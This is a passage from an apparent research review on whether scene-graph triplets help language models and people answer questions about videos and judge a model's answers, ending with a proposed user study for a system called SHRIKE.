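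A reader can often guess an answer from the question alone, so the first task needs a baseline without triplets. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020), crowd workers answered questions about images they couldn't see, using only simpler questions and answers about the same images. When workers had neither the image nor the simpler questions, they were still right 52% of the time.

Pistilli, Peirone and Averta (2026), in *Learning to Evolve Scenes*, included such a baseline in a test on first-person videos. They built SG-Ego, a set of scene graphs for recordings of everyday activities. To check how much the graphs contain, they had the language model Qwen3.5-9B answer questions from EgoSchema, a benchmark about events over several minutes of video:

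| Input besides the question | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.2 |
| Triplets in words | 64.6 |
| Triplets in words, with a picture of each node | 71.6 |
| Video frames | 72.8 |
| Frames and triplets in words | 73.2 |
| Frames, triplets and pictures of the nodes | 74.0 |

The frames raised accuracy by 34.6 points over the baseline, and the words alone raised it by 26.4 points, about three quarters as much.

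The seven-point gap between words alone and words with pictures roughly measures what the labels leave out. Pistilli and colleagues told the model that wrote the triplets to omit colour, size and other visual details, and mapped its words to 1,480 object labels and 387 relation labels. A picture cropped around each object restores some of those details. It can also show that a label is wrong, and it may include part of the background, so some of the seven points come from correcting labels or from the background.

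The 64.6% may be too high for human readers, because the model that read the triplets, Qwen3.5-9B, also wrote them and may interpret its own wording more reliably than a person would. It was also given graphs sampled evenly from the whole video, whereas a trace contains only selected triplets. The test didn't use sound, so it can't show how well a relation such as "louder than" would replace the audio.

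### When triplets beat the video

For very long videos, text can work better than frames. *Graph it first! Enabling Reasoning on Long-form Egocentric Videos through Scene Graphs* (Taluzzi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2026) used first-person cooking videos from the HD-EPIC benchmark, averaging 44.6 minutes of video per question. Gemini Flash 2.0 wrote the graphs, one minute of video at a time. Eight models then answered 1,250 multiple-choice questions from either the graphs or the video.

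Six of the eight models did better with the graphs. Gemini itself improved from 39.48% to 42.70%. InternVL3-14B gained the most, rising from 33.03% to 38.63%. The two that did worse were among the smallest. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, but no baseline gave the models only the question.

These results don't mean the graphs contain more information than the videos. InternVL3 could take only 32 frames, less than one per minute for an average question, while the graphs covered the whole video. Its context window was also too small for many of the graphs, so Taluzzi and colleagues gave it prose summaries instead for 565 of the 1,100 questions it could process. Gemini's result is better evidence because Gemini could take 3,900 frames and never needed the summaries.

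Whether graphs helped Gemini also depended on the type of question. With graphs, its accuracy rose from 51.75% to 61.50% on recipes but fell from 46.00% to 38.00% on short actions. In one failure, the graph left out the numbers on a kitchen scale. In another, the graph recorded that someone was drying their hands but not where the hands were.

The graphs also contained errors. In a manual check of 17.2 minutes of video, 50 of 322 recorded actions were false. For example, one graph recorded a person picking up a bottle when they had put it down. When Gemini read the dataset's human-written narrations instead of the graphs, it averaged 59.53%. Text can evidently support many more correct answers than these graphs did, though the narrations were full sentences, at about 24 per minute.

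Unlike SHRIKE's triplets, the graphs also list events with times in seconds and can connect several objects in one action, such as pouring milk from a bottle into a glass. Both differences help a reader, who could use the times to tell, for example, that a piano came in two seconds before a flute.

### A model that sees only the selected nodes

In both of those experiments, the reader got a graph of the whole video. Tilli and Vu (2024), in *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, built a model that selects a few nodes for each question and answers from those alone. Their study is the closest one on question-specific graphs, though it uses still images and the human-made graphs in GQA.

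Tilli and Vu's model scores each node by comparing its vector with the question's vector. It keeps the top k nodes, with k between two and six, and masks the rest along with their connections. An unselected node can affect the answer only by competing for a place in the selection, so the selected nodes are sufficient by design. SHRIKE's selection is much less strict, since it keeps 10 of 12 slots and leaves the bypass open. An experiment would have to show that the selected slots are sufficient.

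As with SHRIKE's top ten, the scores behind a hard selection are difficult to train. Tilli and Vu tried four ways around this. One of them, IMLE, compares the current selection with the one that would result from shifting the scores in a direction that should reduce the error:

change signal = (current selection − improved selection) / λ

Each selection is a list with 1 for every chosen node and 0 for the others, and λ sets the size of the shift. Suppose the question is "What is the man holding?", the current selection contains the man and the net, and the improved one contains the man and the racket. The signal is 1/λ for the net, −1/λ for the racket and zero for the man. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its signal, so the net's score falls and the racket's rises. IMLE also adds random noise to the scores, and a variant called AIMLE adjusts λ during training.

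Averaged over several training settings, the model answered 93.34% of questions correctly with AIMLE and 92.14% without selection, but the advantage depends on the setting. At the smallest batch size (the number of examples per training step), the version without selection scored 94.57%, slightly above AIMLE's average of 94.29%. AIMLE reached 94.26% at that batch size with only two nodes per question, so a very short explanation can leave accuracy almost unchanged, at least when people have written the graph. Hildebrandt and colleagues found much lower accuracy with machine-made graphs, which is a reason not to expect the same result from a graph that a model writes for a video.

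### Do word-overlap scores show what people prefer?

Tilli and Vu scored the selected nodes by how many words they share with the answer and the question. For n questions, let aᵢ be the answer word, Qᵢ the question's words and sᵢ the words on the selected nodes:

- answer overlap = (1/n) × the number of questions for which aᵢ is in sᵢ
- question overlap = (1/n) × Σ (number of words in Qᵢ that are also in sᵢ) / (number of words in Qᵢ)

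If the words that count in "What is the man holding?" are "man" and "holding", selecting the man and the racket gives an answer overlap of 1 and a question overlap of 0.5. The relation "holding" isn't a node, so it can't match.

These scores are easy to calculate, but they would work poorly for SHRIKE. A trace that listed every instrument would get a perfect score for answer overlap on any question whose answer is an instrument in the video. For "How many instruments are sounding?", a good set of triplets wouldn't contain the answer "three".

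Sixty people each made 18 comparisons (1,080 in total) to test the scores against human judgement. For each comparison, they saw an image, a question, the model's answer, the correct answer and two copies of the graph, each with a different set of selected nodes in green. They chose the set that better supported the model's answer or called it a tie. The graphs showed connections but didn't name the relations, so people were judging sets of objects rather than triplets.

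The methods in the comparison were AIMLE, IMLE and SIMPLE, which trains the selection using each node's probability of being chosen:

| Method | Answer overlap (%) | Question overlap (%) | Won | Tied | Lost | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMLE | 92.66 | 80.86 | 226 | 339 | 155 | 59% |
| SIMPLE | 84.47 | 73.56 | 200 | 257 | 263 | 43% |
| IMLE | 65.15 | 72.88 | 181 | 350 | 189 | 49% |

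Each comparison counts once for both methods in it, so 473 of the 1,080 were ties, or 44%.

Tilli and Vu used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from paired contests, and gave ties a weight of one sixth. The model ranked AIMLE first, SIMPLE second and IMLE third. Both overlap scores gave the same order, so the rank correlations were 1.0. Tilli and Vu concluded that the scores strongly correlate with human preferences.

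That is weak evidence, because three methods can appear in only six orders and a meaningless score would match the correct order by chance a sixth of the time. SIMPLE's second place is also doubtful. It won more comparisons than IMLE but also lost many more, and IMLE won a larger share of its comparisons that weren't ties. Counting each tie as half a win would keep AIMLE first but put IMLE second, lowering Spearman's rank correlation from 1.0 to 0.5.

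A better test would check, for each of the 607 decided comparisons, whether people preferred the selection with the higher overlap. Even a strong result would link overlap only to plausibility, which is what these preferences measure.

SG-Ego and "Graph it first!" have since shown that language models can answer many questions from automatically generated graphs of long videos. But neither paper selects triplets for each question or tests human readers, so they don't show whether a short, question-specific trace would help a person.

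### Predicting the model's answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two tests for measuring simulatability without revealing the answers. In *forward simulation*, people learn from some examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see one input with the model's output and predict the output for a changed version of that input.

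Their design follows four rules:

- People make predictions about different examples from the ones explained to them in the forward test.
- They first make predictions without explanations, to provide a baseline.
- The model is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half, so giving the true answer every time earns only 50%.
- People must make a prediction for every example.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from trained undergraduates in tests of five kinds of explanation for models that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes from tables of data. Only one kind, LIME, clearly helped with either type of data. It raised accuracy on the income task by 11.25 points, with a margin of error of about nine. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how well they did in the counterfactual test, which is another reason to be cautious about preference studies.

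Using language models instead of people as readers makes such tests cheaper. In *ConSim* (2025), a person or a language model reads a description of the task, studies examples of a model's predictions, and then predicts that model's output for new examples. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language-model readers can score well without using the explanations.

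In experiments on text classifiers, some readers got only the task description and the category names, but they still predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half the examples, so the readers must have matched at least 40% of its errors, probably because the same texts were hard for both. A language model reading SHRIKE's triplets might also share some of SHRIKE's mistakes, because SHRIKE learned from labels that similar models wrote.

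Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_1" created another problem, because an explanation could score well just by revealing which category each label stood for. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation method that did only this, and it beat all the real ones. A SHRIKE trace would be equally uninformative if it consisted of (person, play, piano) whenever the model answered "piano". Readers could predict those answers perfectly without learning anything about how SHRIKE reached them.

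Poché and colleagues recommend using a fake method like this as a baseline, testing with several language models, including extra examples of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. The language models they used as readers had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

### Spotting wrong answers

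A trace is of practical use to many users if it helps them notice wrong answers. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* tested for this benefit with 90 people and 10,513 trials. Participants saw an image and a question and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. They then saw the correct answer and the system's five most probable answers.

Six groups of 15 people took part. One group saw no explanations, three each saw a different kind of attention display, one saw everything, and one saw object boxes, a scene graph and a written explanation together. Trials alternated between blocks of five with explanations and blocks without them.

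People who saw explanations predicted more accurately overall than the control group. When the trials are split by whether the system was right, the improvement is statistically significant only for wrong answers. This is encouraging, because users most need help when the system is wrong. But the design can't show how much of the improvement came from the human-written scene graph, since no participant saw it by itself.

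Explanations that people found helpful could also mislead them. People who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted more accurately when the system was right, but less accurately when it was wrong. The group that saw every explanation did no better than the others, and some participants said in interviews that there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted.

More recent evidence suggests that people benefit from knowing whether the details in an explanation are true. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, asked people to judge a vision-language model's answers without seeing the image, as a blind user might have to. They gave each explanation two scores. *Visual fidelity* is the share of its visual details that another model, GPT-4o, confirms from the image. *Contrastiveness* measures how well the explanation supports the chosen answer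 over the alternatives:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all possible answers

Showing people the product of the two scores made their judgements 11.1 points more accurate and made them believe wrong answers 15.4 points less often. Some of this benefit must come from GPT-4o's second look at the image, which the explanation alone couldn't provide.

Triplets suit both scores because each triplet can be checked as a separate claim. In the earlier piano example, (person, play, piano) and (piano, louder than, flute) are both true, so their fidelity would be 100%. But they are equally consistent with the flute having come in first. If "piano" and "flute" are the only options and get equal support, contrastiveness is 0.5, and a user would see that the trace doesn't settle the question.

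### A study for video with sound

A study of whether triplets help people spot SHRIKE's errors could show them a question and SHRIKE's answer, then ask whether the answer is right. Four groups would see different things alongside it:

| Added information | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | How well people do without triplets |
| SHRIKE's selected triplets | Whether the trace helps |
| SHRIKE's triplets from another video with the same question and answer | Whether any relevant-looking triplets have the same effect |
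| Correct triplets written by people | How much a true description would help |

Half of each group would watch the video once with sound, and the other half wouldn't see or hear it. Those who watch the video can check the triplets against it, while the rest can only notice when the triplets contradict the answer or don't support it.

Half of the SHRIKE answers in the test should be wrong, and annotators should sort the wrong answers by what is wrong with the trace. If SHRIKE answers "flute" while its triplets support "piano", a careful reader can spot the conflict without the video. If a false triplet supports "flute", the reader needs the video to catch the error. If none of the triplets bears on the question, they can't directly show that the answer is wrong. Averaging the three cases together could hide a large benefit from the triplets in the first case.

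The results should show separately how often people accept right and wrong answers. These invented figures are for 100 of each:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triplets | 70 | 90 | 60% |
| Triplets make people suspicious | 50 | 70 | 60% |
| Triplets help people tell right from wrong | 50 | 88 | 69% |

In the second and third rows, people catch the same number of errors, but only in the third do they make better judgements overall.

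To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, the study would need about 350 independent judgements in each of the eight half-groups. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, however. If each person judged 20 answers and the correlation between one person's judgements was 0.05, each half-group would need about 690 judgements, which means 35 people per half-group and 280 in all. The analysis should also allow for some questions being easier than others.

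A second part could use counterfactual simulation. People would see a video, its triplets and SHRIKE's answer, then predict the answer after a specific change, such as muting the piano or swapping the left and right sides of the picture. Researchers would run SHRIKE on the changed video to check the predictions. If SHRIKE still answered "piano" after the piano was muted, people who had relied on (person, play, piano) would have predicted wrongly, and the trace would have misled them about how the model works.
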